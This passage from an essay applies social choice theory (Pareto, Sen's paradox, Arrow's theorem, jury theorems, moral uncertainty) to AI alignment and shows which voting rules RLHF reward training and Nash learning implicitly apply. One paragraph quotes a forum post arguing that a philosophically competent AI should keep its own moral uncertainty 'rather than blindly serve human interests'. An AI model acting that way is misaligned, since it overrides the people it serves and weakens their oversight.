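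Bossert and Suzumura go slightly beyond unanimity by weakening transitivity. They require only that the ranking contain no cycle with a strict preference in it, and they replace IIA with neutrality. A large majority can then also decide how two options rank, provided that the share of people opposed, ignoring anyone who is indifferent, is smaller than one divided by the number of options. With four options, the share must be below a quarter. Suppose the ranking had a cycle through all four options. If fewer than a quarter of people opposed each of its four steps, somebody would have to agree with every step, and that person's own preferences would be circular.

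A majority of 751 to 249 could therefore settle a choice between two of four answers, which is close to what Wicksell had in mind. In the five-person example, four against one would be enough, but three against two would not. When there are at least as many options as people, only a unanimous preference is enough. A language model can write far more answers than it has users, so the designer would have to draw up a shortlist before using a smaller majority.

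### How little unanimity settles

In the five-person example, the Pareto principle excludes only D. Suppose *n* people rank two options independently and at random. The chance that they all prefer the first is (½)ⁿ, and the chance that they all prefer the second is the same, so they all agree with probability 2 × (½)ⁿ = 2¹⁻ⁿ. Real people's preferences aren't random, and agreement is more likely when people tend to prefer the same option, so the last column of the table assumes that each person has a 90 per cent chance of preferring the first.

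| People | Chance of agreement, random preferences | Chance of agreement, 90% lean the same way |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.25% | 59% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 35% |
| 30 | 1 in 537 million | 4% |
| 100 | practically none | 0.003% |

Even when most people agree, a large group will usually include someone who doesn't. Envy makes unanimity even harder to reach. In the Mises Institute's *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics*, Murray Rothbard quotes the economist Melvin Reder, who complained that because of envy, we can't say that welfare would rise even if everyone had more of everything.

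These figures somewhat understate how much the Pareto principle rules out, because they apply only when both options are worth considering. Most of what a language model could write is gibberish, and all five people would prefer C to a page of random letters. So unanimity excludes nearly all possible answers, but the few that remain include the ones people argue about.

One response is Sen's Pareto-extension rule, which ranks one option above another if at least one person prefers it and nobody prefers the other, and otherwise ranks the two as tied. Sen proved that if the social ranking must compare every pair of options but only its strict preferences must be transitive, this is the only rule that satisfies unrestricted domain, IIA, strong Pareto and anonymity.

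In the example, this gives the same result as an oligarchy of all five people, which ties every pair except C and D. These ties are strange because if A and C were equal, a small improvement to A that all five welcomed would put it ahead. But the two opponents would still prefer C to the improved A, so the rule would call them tied again. Leaving the pair unranked, as Weymark's rule does, seems to describe the disagreement more accurately. As Weymark notes, whether a pair is tied or unranked makes no difference to which options are still available. Nothing beats A, B or C under either rule, so the designer has to choose among them on other grounds. Even rough comparisons of people's utility, of the kind Sen called partial comparability, would let the designer settle more.

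### The compensation test

In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks tried to extend unanimity to changes that leave some people worse off. A change passes their test if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, even if the winners never pay.

In the earlier case, each supporter would pay $50 to replace B with A, and each opponent would pay $200 for the reverse. If the system now gives A, switching to C is worth $190 to each opponent and costs each supporter the equivalent of $30. If each opponent paid $60 and each supporter received $40, all five would prefer the switch. The switch therefore passes the test, even if the opponents never pay.

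But if nobody pays, the three supporters are worse off, even though the opponents could have compensated them. Rothbard makes this objection and adds that actual compensation would be hard to arrange, since people could exaggerate their losses or say that no sum was enough. Without payment, the test treats every dollar as equally important, whoever has it, just as the one-dollar scheme for comparing utilities does. A change can therefore pass merely because the winners are richer.

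The test can also contradict itself, as the economist Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941. Suppose Ann and Bob both like having one loaf and one bottle of wine better than two of either, and compare two situations:

| | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 loaves | 1 bottle |
| Second | 1 loaf | 2 bottles |

If they move from the first to the second, Bob could give Ann a bottle. He would then have one bottle, as before, and Ann would have a loaf and a bottle, which she prefers to two loaves. So the move passes. But if they move back, Ann could give Bob a loaf. She would have one loaf, as before, and he would have a loaf and a bottle, which he prefers to two bottles. That move passes too, so each situation counts as an improvement on the other.

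Scitovsky suggested approving a change only if it passes the test and the reverse change fails. This avoids the contradiction here, but it still allows uncompensated losses. If the winners actually compensate the losers, we no longer need a special test, because everyone prefers the change together with the payments. Compensation is a useful way to reach agreement when money is available, but who has to pay still depends on the starting point, and how much each side can pay depends on its wealth.

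### Sen's liberal paradox

The complaint so far has been that unanimity settles too little. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) gave a reason to doubt unanimity even where it applies. In his example, there is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, and either a prude reads it, a lewd man reads it, or nobody does.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
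| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

The prude would rather suffer through the book himself than let the lewd man enjoy it. The lewd man would like to read it, but would prefer that the prude have to read it.

Suppose we want people to decide for themselves what they read. The prude should then decide between reading the book himself and nobody reading it. He prefers that nobody read it, so that ranks higher. The lewd man should likewise decide between reading it himself and nobody reading it. He prefers to read it, so his reading it ranks higher. But both men prefer the prude reading it to the lewd man reading it, so weak Pareto ranks the prude reading it higher. These rankings form a cycle, so whichever option we pick, another ranks above it.

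Sen proved that any rule produces such cycles for some preference profiles if it satisfies weak Pareto and lets each of at least two people decide at least one pair of options. Unlike Arrow's theorem, Sen's doesn't use IIA.

Hillinger and Lapham replied that liberalism protects a choice only when it doesn't affect anyone else's welfare. Sen pointed out in his 1971 reply that this principle would protect people's freedom only when nobody objected, and would demand nothing that the Pareto principle didn't already demand. Others blame the liberty condition. Chang's *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000) explains that economists normally assume any reasonable idea of social welfare satisfies the Pareto principle. The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argued that if a principle of fairness or rights sometimes makes everybody worse off, that counts against the principle.

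An error theorist doesn't believe the two men have a moral right to choose their own reading, but may still want people to run their own lives. Serving the men's preferences, including the nosy ones, would mean giving the book to the prude. Leaving them alone would mean that the lewd man reads it, which both like less. They could sign a contract under which the prude reads it, but he would then want to put it down, and somebody would have to check that he didn't. A designer can face the same conflict when users control their own settings but also care about each other's. A designer who would rather not build a system that checks up on people in this way has a reason to overrule a unanimous preference, and the reason doesn't depend on any moral fact.

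The paradox doesn't arise in the five-person example, because everyone gets the same answer and there is no private choice to protect.

### Agreeing because of different beliefs

People can also agree on a plan because they disagree about what will happen. The obituary *Philippe Mongin* gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident of winning. Mongin called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity.

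Suppose a court will rule on an assisted-dying case next month, and the designer proposes that the system argue for whichever side wins. Supporters and opponents are each 97 per cent sure that their own side will win. Everyone expects a utility of 0.97 from this plan, compared with 0.4 from C for each supporter and 0.95 for each opponent. All five prefer the plan to C, so ex ante Pareto ranks the plan higher.

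But the supporters gain from the plan only if their chance of winning is above 40 per cent, and the opponents gain only if that chance is below 5 per cent, so no single estimate would make it a good bet for both. Someone who wants to please the five today would accept the plan, as Critch and Russell's cake-dividing robot would. But one side is badly mistaken, which is a reason to refuse for anyone who cares what the five end up with.

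The fruit lovers from Harsanyi's theorem show why ex ante Pareto can conflict with expected utility theory. Suppose Ann thinks there is a 90 per cent chance of rain tomorrow and Bob thinks the chance is 10 per cent.

1. Compare giving Ann an apple if it rains with giving her one if it stays dry. Bob doesn't care and Ann prefers the first, so strong Pareto ranks it higher. If the social ordering satisfies expected utility theory, it must treat rain as more likely than not.
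2. Compare giving Bob a strawberry if it rains with giving him one if it stays dry. Ann doesn't care and Bob prefers the second, so strong Pareto ranks that higher. The social ordering must therefore treat rain as less likely than not.

No probability satisfies both requirements. Mongin reports the general result that, under some technical conditions, strong Pareto is incompatible with expected utility theory when people differ in both beliefs and values. Weak Pareto permits only a kind of dictatorship, in which the social ordering uses one person's probabilities or one person's utilities. If Ann and Bob differed only in their values, Harsanyi's weighted sum would work. If they differed only in their beliefs, the social ordering could use an average of their probabilities.

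According to Mongin, most writers on this theorem keep expected utility theory and give up ex ante Pareto. A less drastic option is to follow unanimous preferences only when people agree on both the probabilities and the values behind them. This avoids the contradiction, but Mongin shows that it can still go wrong. Suppose one ball in ten in an urn is white. Two people each draw a ball in secret and put it back. You then ask each of them separately how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn was even (none or two). Both answer 10 per cent.

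Someone who drew a white ball would give that answer, because the total is even only if the other person drew a white ball too. Someone who drew a black ball would have said 90 per cent. So both must have drawn white balls, and the total is certainly even. You should bet against them even though they agree and may want exactly the same things. If they had talked to each other, they would have changed their minds. An AI system that questions its users one at a time may be in a similar position.

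We could try to avoid all this by applying the principle only ex post. Mongin thinks one powerful criticism of this solution is that outcomes are seldom final. For example, the five people agree only in preferring C to D, and perhaps each side does so because it expects a fair hearing to win readers over. The two sides can't both be right, and if C mostly persuades people to favour assisted dying, the opponents would have done better with D.

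Or perhaps nobody is mistaken, and each side is glad to see its own arguments set out and willing to put up with the other's. Mongin would call this agreement spurious too, because the two sides' reasons conflict. In a version of his main example, everybody in a poor country supports building a bridge to a richer neighbour, and everybody knows it will end the country's traditional way of life and bring convenience to the poor. One group wants only the first effect and the other only the second, but each thinks the bridge worth having on balance. Mongin holds that an observer would still have to decide whose reasons were better, and that the agreement doesn't settle that.

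I don't think a designer who wants to serve preferences should follow him here. In an ordinary sale, the baker prefers the money to the bread and the customer prefers the bread to the money. They agree to trade for opposite reasons, and both get what they wanted. The court plan is different because one side will get its least favourite answer, which it had thought very unlikely.

### Which form of the claim survives

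If there are no moral facts, unanimity loses its moral authority along with every other principle. An error theorist can still have reasons to adopt principles other than unanimity. A designer without favourites has a reason to adopt anonymity, and one who wants people to run their own lives has a reason to protect some of their choices from everybody else.

The case for unanimity is stronger when limited to designers who want to satisfy people's preferences and care at least a little about each person. If everyone prefers C to D, and would still prefer it after sharing what they know, such a designer has a reason to rank C above D, whatever *w* is. Few designers would want to give up this principle, though some reward models trained on people's choices violate it anyway. In the five-person example, unanimity excludes at most D. It may not exclude even D if the two sides prefer C only because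 they hold opposite beliefs about whom C will persuade.

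## Would moral realism settle the matter?

Some people who work on AI alignment have argued that alignment is impossible in principle unless there are moral facts, because people's values conflict and an AI system would otherwise have no way to choose between them. Taken literally, this is wrong, since majority voting picks A and the Borda count picks C whether or not there are moral facts. The more serious worry is that any such rule would only reflect what somebody happened to prefer, when alignment was supposed to be for everybody.

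If there are moral facts, a designer who believes that a rule is right can be mistaken about it. People may be unable to know those facts, so the designer would still have to rely on what people believe or prefer, but relying on beliefs is different from relying on preferences. An engineer has to rely on beliefs about how much weight a bridge will bear, and that doesn't make the bridge's strength a matter of taste.

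How much this helps depends on which facts there are. Moral realism is only the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone prefers or believes. For someone combining preferences, three kinds of fact would be useful:

- A true ranking, which puts the four answers in order of how good they are, whatever the five people want.
- A true weighing rule, which settles how to trade one person's interests against another's.
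- True comparisons of well-being, which give the size of each person's gain or loss.

A true ranking of the answers would make it unnecessary to aggregate people's preferences. If D is truly the best answer, the system should give D even though all five people prefer C. A realist may accept that, but a designer who does is no longer trying to serve people's preferences.

A weighing rule and comparisons of well-being are more useful together than apart. If the true rule is to maximize total well-being, the designer still needs a value for *w*, the relative weight on each opponent of assisted dying. If *w* is truly 1.1, C has the highest total well-being, but a designer could accept that comparison and still choose A because the majority prefers it.

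If comparisons of well-being are only about what people feel or want, they don't depend on moral realism, since an error theorist can accept them.

### Moral facts and Arrow's theorem

Arrow's theorem is about rules that turn people's rankings of outcomes into a collective ranking. A true ranking of outcomes need not come from people's rankings, so the theorem doesn't prove that there could be no such thing as a social good. According to *10 remarks on the foundations of welfare economics*, moral sceptics in economics may be especially attached to the belief that it does.

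Arrow's conditions would be incompatible even if there were moral facts. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, "a theorem is a theorem", whatever its terms stand for. A realist can still argue that one of the conditions is morally mistaken.

The encyclopedia describes Fleurbaey's argument of this kind against IIA. Ann has ten apples and two oranges, and Bob has three apples and eleven oranges. We could give Ann one of Bob's apples and one of his oranges. Ann would always favor this and Bob would always oppose it, but whether it creates or removes envy depends on whether either of them would rather have the other's basket. If a division without envy is fairer, which division is better can change even though neither person's preference between the two has changed, and IIA doesn't allow that.

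A realist has to give up one of the conditions, as everyone else does, even after adding the moral facts that Arrow left out, such as facts about rights and equality. The conditions already leave room for those facts, since even IIA lets the rule take account of what the options are like. The theorem still implies a dictator, and rights and equality can then make a difference only where the dictator is indifferent. An error theorist who dislikes envy could drop IIA as well and end up with the same rule, but the realist would add that other designers ought to drop it too.

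### When votes are evidence

If a question has a true answer, people's votes can be evidence about it, and choosing a voting rule becomes a problem of estimation. The best-known result is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. Suppose a group votes between two options, one of which is correct, and each voter independently has the same chance, above one half, of being right. Then the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group, and the probability approaches certainty as the group grows.

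If three voters are each independently right 60 per cent of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.648. With five voters the probability is 0.683, and with 101 it is about 0.98.

Some majorities are still weak evidence. Suppose five such voters split three to two between A and B, and nothing else favours either answer. Two votes on each side cancel out, leaving one, so the majority has only a 60 per cent chance of being right. If all five had agreed, the chance would be 88 per cent.

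Treating votes as evidence also removes the reason for counting everyone equally. If the two opponents are each right 70 per cent of the time and the three supporters 60 per cent, there is about a 62 per cent chance that the two are right and the three wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Jury Theorems* reports the general result that the most reliable rule weights votes by competence and gives a negative weight to anyone who is usually wrong. So a realist might have a reason, independent of taste, to prefer one rule to another. But the designer would have to know who is good at moral questions, which is hard to test without already knowing some of the answers.

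Dietrich and Spiekermann's main criticism is that the theorem's two assumptions, independence and competence, are hard to justify together. Voters usually share evidence, so they tend to be right or wrong at the same time. If an innocent defendant looks exactly like the murderer in a security video, most jurors will convict, and adding jurors makes a wrong majority more likely. We could restore independence by considering just the cases with that video, but the jurors aren't competent in those cases.

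They propose a weaker assumption, roughly that voters face helpful evidence at least as often as equally misleading evidence. Suppose each voter has a 70 per cent chance of being right on four-fifths of questions and a 30 per cent chance on the rest, where the evidence is misleading. One voter is then right 62 per cent of the time and a majority of three 67 per cent. Very large groups approach 80 per cent but never pass it, because they nearly always get the misleading questions wrong.

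Shared error may be a particular danger in ethics. Dale and Saad discuss the argument that natural selection shaped our values without tracking moral truth. They compare this to discovering that a pill made you believe baobab trees are native to Australia. The belief might still be true, but you would no longer be justified in holding it. If everybody had taken the same pill, a vote wouldn't help you find out whether the belief was true.

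On the most ambitious version of this argument, there are moral truths but we can't even make a reasonable guess at them. Dale and Saad say that aligning AI with the correct values would then be intractable, though they stress that such arguments are extremely controversial. Telling the system to follow the true moral theory, whatever it is, wouldn't avoid the problem, because the decision to aim at that theory also relies on a value judgment. An error theorist who only wants to serve people's preferences doesn't face this difficulty, since those preferences are much easier to find out.

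### When votes are only preferences

The jury theorem doesn't apply when people's interests simply conflict. If three friends want Thai food and two want pizza, there is no correct answer for the majority to find.

Much depends on what people think they are voting on. Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of the 2016 British referendum on membership of the European Union. Voters could describe their own preferences or make a claim, which could be wrong, about which outcome was better for the country. The ballot question was what the country "should" do, and whether there is a fact about that depends partly on metaethics.

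The rankings in the five-person example are preferences, so "I prefer A" and "I prefer B" can both be true when different people say them. A designer could instead ask the five which answer would be best for all of them. But the five could treat that as a factual question only after agreeing on what "best for all" means, and that agreement would amount to choosing an aggregation rule.

One version of the jury theorem does cover preferences. People can be wrong about what they really want, and under plausible conditions a majority vote in a large group is likely to pick the option most of them truly prefer. An error theorist can accept this, because it shows that majority voting is a good way to find out what most people want, but not that the majority should get its way.

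### Ideal advisors who disagree

According to ideal-advisor theories, moral facts are facts about what people would prefer if they were rational, well informed and impartial. This isn't realism in the strict sense, because the moral facts depend on preferences, but a person or a whole society could still be wrong about those facts. The theories also avoid the strange kind of fact that John Mackie objected to, since what people would prefer is a matter of psychology.

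If the advisors all agree, the moral truth is whatever they agree on. Adler (2016), in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, asks what the moral truth would be if they didn't, and proposes conditions much like Arrow's:

- If every advisor prefers X to Y, then X is better. The advisors can't all be mistaken, because their preferences are what make it better.
- If every advisor ranks X at least as high as Y, then X is at least as good.
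- The advisors count equally.
- How X compares with Y depends only on how the advisors rank those two.

Unlike Arrow, Adler allows the moral ranking to leave some options unranked. If the advisors could disagree in any possible way about three or more options, only the unanimity rule that Weymark derived for ordinary preferences meets the conditions.

If the five people became ideal advisors and still ranked the four answers as they do now, it would be a moral fact that C is better than D, but there would be no fact about how A, B and C compare. A designer who follows only unanimous preferences gets the same ranking without any moral facts.

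Perhaps ideal advisors couldn't disagree so widely. It is hard to imagine any of them preferring the torture of 100,000 babies to the torture of none. If their possible disagreements about some set of options were limited enough, majority voting could give a consistent moral ranking of that set. But Adler also requires that the same pattern of preferences always produce the same moral ranking, since only the advisors' preferences are supposed to matter. Then if they could disagree in every way about even one set of three options, such as a physical injury, a loss of liberty and a period of suffering, the unanimity rule must apply to every other set of three as well.

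The philosopher Michael Smith has argued that fully rational people would agree. He holds that a desire is rationally justified only if other people could also see its justification. Adler thinks it is reasonable either to believe or to doubt this. One person might prefer Renaissance painting because it fits the values they grew up with, while another prefers modern painting for the same kind of reason. Each can understand the other's explanation without coming to share the preference. Smith also held that if rational people wouldn't agree, there are no moral facts. If he is right about that and the advisors do disagree, error theory is true.

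It would help if we could compare how strongly different advisors prefer things, but Adler doubts that we can. We might say that curing Ron's chronic headaches would make a much bigger difference to his life than a larger television would, but we don't say that giving to Oxfam instead of Greenpeace would make a bigger difference to his "moral satisfaction". Adler suggests that moral preferences may only be rankings. That seems too strong, since people often say that one wrong is far worse than another. But such judgments compare gaps within one person's moral view, and to add up several advisors' views we would need a unit that they all shared.

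A stricter realist can avoid these problems by denying that anyone's preferences, however ideal, make anything right. But as Adler points out, the advisors might then all agree and still be wrong.

### Several objective values

Facts that have nothing to do with preferences may also need combining. Suppose happiness, liberty and equality are all objectively valuable, and that three policies compare like this:

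| Value | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | X | Y | Z |
| Liberty | Y | Z | X |
| Equality | Z | X | Y |

If we rank the policies by what most of the values favour, we get the majority cycle again, with values in place of voters. Even if every row of the table were an objective fact, we still wouldn't know which policy was best overall.

Kenneth May used the same idea in 1954 to explain why people in experiments often had circular preferences when they chose between options two at a time. He proposed that they picked whichever option was better by more of the criteria they cared about.

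The philosopher Susan Hurley denied that Arrow's theorem applies to moral values. People could have had different preferences, so a rule for combining them has to work for many possible sets of preferences. But, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes her argument, a moral criterion such as liberty can rank a given set of policies in only one way.

This resembles Samuelson's objection that a society has only one profile, and we can reply in the same way, by replacing IIA with neutrality. If happiness prevails over liberty and equality in one choice, neutrality requires that it prevail in every choice where it conflicts with both.

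Someone who believes in several values has good reason to reject neutrality, because it ignores how much of each value is at stake. A lot of happiness might outweigh a little liberty, even if a little happiness wouldn't outweigh a lot of liberty. But that judgment requires an exchange rate between happiness and liberty, just as adding up people's utilities requires *w*. There may be a fact about what the rate is, but it doesn't follow from happiness and liberty both being valuable.

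### Not knowing which moral theory is true

Realists are also often unsure which moral theory is true. Suppose a designer is 60 per cent confident in a theory that scores the four answers the way the supporters of assisted dying do, and 40 per cent confident in one that scores them the way the opponents do. The simplest policy is to follow the more likely theory and give answer A.

*Moral Uncertainty* (2020), by the philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, argues against that policy. In one of its cases, Susan thinks it equally likely that the welfare of chimpanzees matters morally and that it doesn't. She has three options:

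| Option | If chimpanzees don't matter | If chimpanzees matter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Permissible | Extremely wrong |
| 2 | Slightly wrong | Slightly wrong |
| 3 | Extremely wrong | Permissible |

The book favours option 2. Susan can be certain that this option is wrong, but it is the only one with no risk of her doing something terrible.

More generally, the book recommends averaging how good each option is according to the different theories, weighted by one's confidence in them. For our designer, A scores 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and C scores 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.62, so C wins. Harsanyi's impartial observer got the same figures, and they have the same weakness here. Each theory's scores have their own unit, so the designer needs a *w* to compare theories instead of people. If the stakes are nine-tenths as large according to the less likely theory, C's score falls to 0.58 and A wins.

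We could try to avoid comparing the stakes, either by normalizing the theories' scores or by using only their rankings. In *Will MacAskill on normative uncertainty*, MacAskill recommends the Borda count for theories that only rank options, mainly because becoming more confident in a theory then never makes the result worse according to that theory. Here, the Borda count picks C.

Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, objects that methods which avoid comparing the stakes can lead to a series of choices that is worse according to every theory one has any confidence in. To see how this can happen with the Borda count, take three equally likely theories and three yes-or-no decisions. Each time, "yes" is better by 1 unit according to two of the theories and worse by 5 according to the third, which is a different theory each time. The Borda count picks "yes" all three times,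 since the designer has two-thirds confidence in theories that rank it higher. But according to each theory, the three choices together are worth 1 + 1 − 5 = −3 compared with choosing "no" every time. Fixed weights on the theories would have produced at least one "no", but someone would have had to choose the weights.

Dale and Saad favour a parliamentary approach to alignment. In a moral parliament, imaginary delegates for different moral theories usually negotiate and vote, so it needs a voting rule too.

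### An unknown answer and no answer

A realist can reply that not knowing an answer is different from there being no answer. *Moral Uncertainty* uses the example of a bet that pays $1 if the thousandth digit of π is a 7. If you haven't worked it out, it is reasonable to put the chance at one in ten and pay up to 10 cents for the bet. But there is a right answer that you could calculate (it is 9, counting from the decimal point). Similarly, if *w* has a true value, a designer who sets it at 0.9 is making an estimate. The designer then has a reason to keep looking for a better one and to build a system that people can correct later.

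This is a real advantage. An error theorist can keep investigating too, because the five people might change their minds once they knew more, or a rule might turn out to serve the designer's aims badly. But suppose two designers agree about everything else and still disagree about *w*. The error theorist thinks they simply want different things. The realist can think one of them has missed something, which gives the designers a reason to keep arguing.

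The search for moral truth could also conflict with serving people. The forum post *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* suggests that a philosophically competent AI should have its own moral uncertainty and keep its options open, "rather than blindly serve human interests/values/intent". A commenter replied that this may wrongly picture AI systems as natural agents. But if the post is right, the five people might ask for C and get a system that was still unsure whether C was right.

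The comparison with π also makes the realist's position look stronger than it is. Mathematicians agree on how to calculate the digits of π, and anyone can check the result, but nobody has a comparable method for calculating *w*. Two designers who both believe in moral facts could study the question for years and still settle on 0.9 and 1.1, so one system would give A and the other C. If there is a fact about *w*, at least one designer is mistaken, but they would have no agreed way to find out which.

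## Which aggregation rules AI training applies

Few developers of language models choose a voting rule for combining people's preferences. Most train their models on conflicting human judgments, and the training procedure settles the conflicts. An and Du (2026) say in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that common training objectives apply specific voting rules, most notably the Borda count, even when designers mean to stay neutral. A designer can therefore end up with A or C without considering *w*, the relative weight on each opponent of assisted dying.

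### From comparisons to a reward model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps:

1. People called annotators see a prompt with two responses and say which response they prefer.
2. A reward model learns to give each response a score that predicts these choices.
3. Further training makes the language model more likely to write high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from the model it started as.

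The second step normally uses the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the gap between two scores into a probability. If responses y and z have scores r(y) and r(z), then

probability that an annotator prefers y to z = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Equal scores give 50 per cent, a gap of 1 gives 73 per cent and a gap of 3 gives 95 per cent. For each comparison, let d be the score of the response the annotator preferred minus the score of the other one. Training looks for the scores that minimize the total, over all comparisons, of

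log(1 + e⁻ᵈ)

Under the Bradley–Terry loss, a correct prediction with a gap of 2 between the two scores adds 0.13 to the total, and a wrong one with the same gap adds 2.13.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this approach treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth. That assumption fits votes about a matter of fact better than it fits the five people in our example, who want different things.

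*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) questions whether annotators always have a stable preference. Some labels reflect weak preferences that depend on context, and some reflect no preference at all. Random labels can change the result if one side gives more of them. If the three supporters of assisted dying chose at random more than a third of the time and the two opponents never did, C would beat A head to head on average.

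### Why the usual loss gives the Borda count

Suppose the five people compare every pair of answers, and the reward model can give each answer any score it likes, independently of the others. If we raise r(y) slightly, the total loss changes in proportion to the difference between two sums, both taken over the other answers z: the sum of the predicted probabilities σ(r(y) − r(z)), minus the sum of the actual shares of people who prefer y to z. At the minimum this difference is zero, so

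sum of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = sum of the shares who prefer y to z

The right-hand side is y's Borda score divided by the number of people. Adding a half to each side, to count y as tied with itself, turns the left-hand side into f(r(y)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(z)) over all answers z, including y. The function f is the same for every answer and increases with t, so an answer with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward.

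Halpern and colleagues trace the equation behind this proof to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on tournament results. In the five-person example it works out as follows, with each cell showing the share of people who prefer the answer on the left to the one at the top:

| | A | B | C | D | Sum | Fitted reward | Majority contests won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.32 | 3 |
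| B | 0.4 | – | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.2 | −0.32 | 0 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.6 | – | 1 | 2.0 | 0.54 | 2 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | – | 1.0 | −0.54 | 1 |

C gets the highest reward. The fitted rewards imply that only 45 per cent of people prefer A to C, when in fact 60 per cent do. The error arises because each answer has a single reward. Everybody prefers C to D, which raises C's reward, and that also raises the predicted share of people who prefer C to A.

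Halpern and colleagues say that the Borda count favours responses that are broadly acceptable over ones that a narrow majority loves and everyone else hates. The classic complaint about the Borda count is that it rewards blandness, and someone who wanted a frank answer about assisted dying might find C bland.

The third step shifts probability towards answers with higher rewards, rather than always selecting the top one. If training works perfectly, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is its reward and β sets how strongly training favours higher rewards. If the four answers start out equally likely, a β of 1 gives C a probability of 39 per cent and A 31 per cent. A β of 10 gives C 90 per cent and A 10 per cent. The result depends on the starting model as well as on the annotators. If that model was ten times as likely to write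 A as C, A would still be slightly ahead at a β of 10.

### Majority labels and Nash learning

Many developers collect several labels for each pair of answers and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues point out that this changes the voting rule. Training then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many others they beat in majority contests. The last column of the table shows the resulting order, which is A, C, D, B.

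The five annotators still have the same preferences. The developer has only discarded the difference between a three-to-two vote and a five-to-nothing vote, but C had been ahead because of the unanimous vote against D. A developer might easily regard discarding the margins as cleaning the data.

Nash learning from human feedback, which Google DeepMind introduced, trains a model to predict how likely people are to prefer one response to another, instead of giving each response a score. It then looks for a policy (a way of choosing responses, possibly at random) that no other policy beats. In practice, it does this by training a language model against versions of itself.

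For a single prompt, and without the penalty for moving away from the starting model, the result is a maximal lottery. The margin of y over z is the share of people who prefer y minus the share who prefer z. A maximal lottery assigns probabilities to the answers so that, if we draw one answer from it and another from any rival lottery, the expected margin of the first over the second is never negative. In the three-person cycle from the discussion of Arrow's theorem, the maximal lottery gives each option a probability of one third. Any single option has an expected margin of zero against this lottery, because it beats one of the three options, loses to another by the same margin and ties with itself.

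An answer that beats every other by majority vote is a Condorcet winner, and the maximal lottery always picks it. In the five-person example, A is the Condorcet winner, so Nash learning gives A every time.

In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) recommend Nash learning partly because it can preserve minority preferences by mixing responses. They prove that, barring ties, it mixes responses only when there is no Condorcet winner. The five-person example has a Condorcet winner, so Nash learning always gives the two opponents of assisted dying the answer they like least. The usual loss gives them their second choice, although critics accuse it of ignoring minorities.

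### How common are majority cycles?

Liu and colleagues also prove that, barring ties, a reward model can agree with the majority on every pair of responses only if the majority's preferences contain no cycle. With three responses, about 6 per cent of the possible ways to divide a population among the six rankings produce a cycle. With at least three annotators, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows.

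*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, by Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), describes its result as being about a growing pool of annotators, but the theorem covers a fixed number of annotators and a growing list of responses.

This result is less alarming than it sounds. It assumes that each annotator's ranking is an independent draw from the same distribution, with a fixed limit on how much more popular some responses can be than others. That is only somewhat more realistic than the assumption Gerry Mackie criticized, that all rankings are equally likely. A single cycle among three bad responses out of thousands also counts, though it would hardly matter.

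The probability of a Condorcet winner is more useful to know, because Nash learning settles on one response only when one exists. Under the same assumptions and with five annotators, that probability falls roughly in proportion to n^(−2/3), where n is the number of responses. Multiplying the number of responses by 1,000 makes a Condorcet winner about 100 times less likely. If this roughly holds for real annotators, Nash learning will often produce a lottery.

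Whether a reward model runs into a cycle also depends on how finely it distinguishes responses. Dong and colleagues give an example with three responses in a cycle, where two-thirds of people prefer each one to the next. A coarse model that can't tell the first response from the third has to score them equally, even though two-thirds of people prefer the third. A finer model can score all three separately but still can't fit the cycle, because three scores can't each be higher than the next all the way round. More detail reduces the first kind of error and exposes more of the second. In tests on synthetic data and three real datasets, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

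### Rare answers and near-duplicates

Like the Borda count, AI training is sensitive to options like D. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the fitted reward depends on how the developer samples the responses that annotators compare. If the developer leaves D out, the usual loss gives rewards of 0.27 to A, 0 to C and −0.27 to B, so A wins.

The developer doesn't even have to leave D out. Suppose the two responses in each comparison are random draws, and let *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* be how often each answer comes up. We can compare how A and C do against each possible opponent, counting an answer as tied with itself:

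| Opponent | A's share | C's share | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| D | 0.6 | 1 | −0.4 |

A's overall lead is proportional to 0.1*a* + 0.1*c* − 0.4*d*, so C wins only if *d* is more than a quarter of *a* + *c*. When the other answers are equally common, A and C tie if D comes up half as often as each of them, and A wins if D is rarer than that. Developers often sample these responses from a language model, so how often that model declines a question can decide which answer wins.

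Near-duplicates cause the same problem. If the model writes four versions of A and one of each other answer, A wins, since 0.4 + 0.1 is more than 0.4. A also wins if the model writes four versions of C instead, because A beats each version of C by three votes to two.

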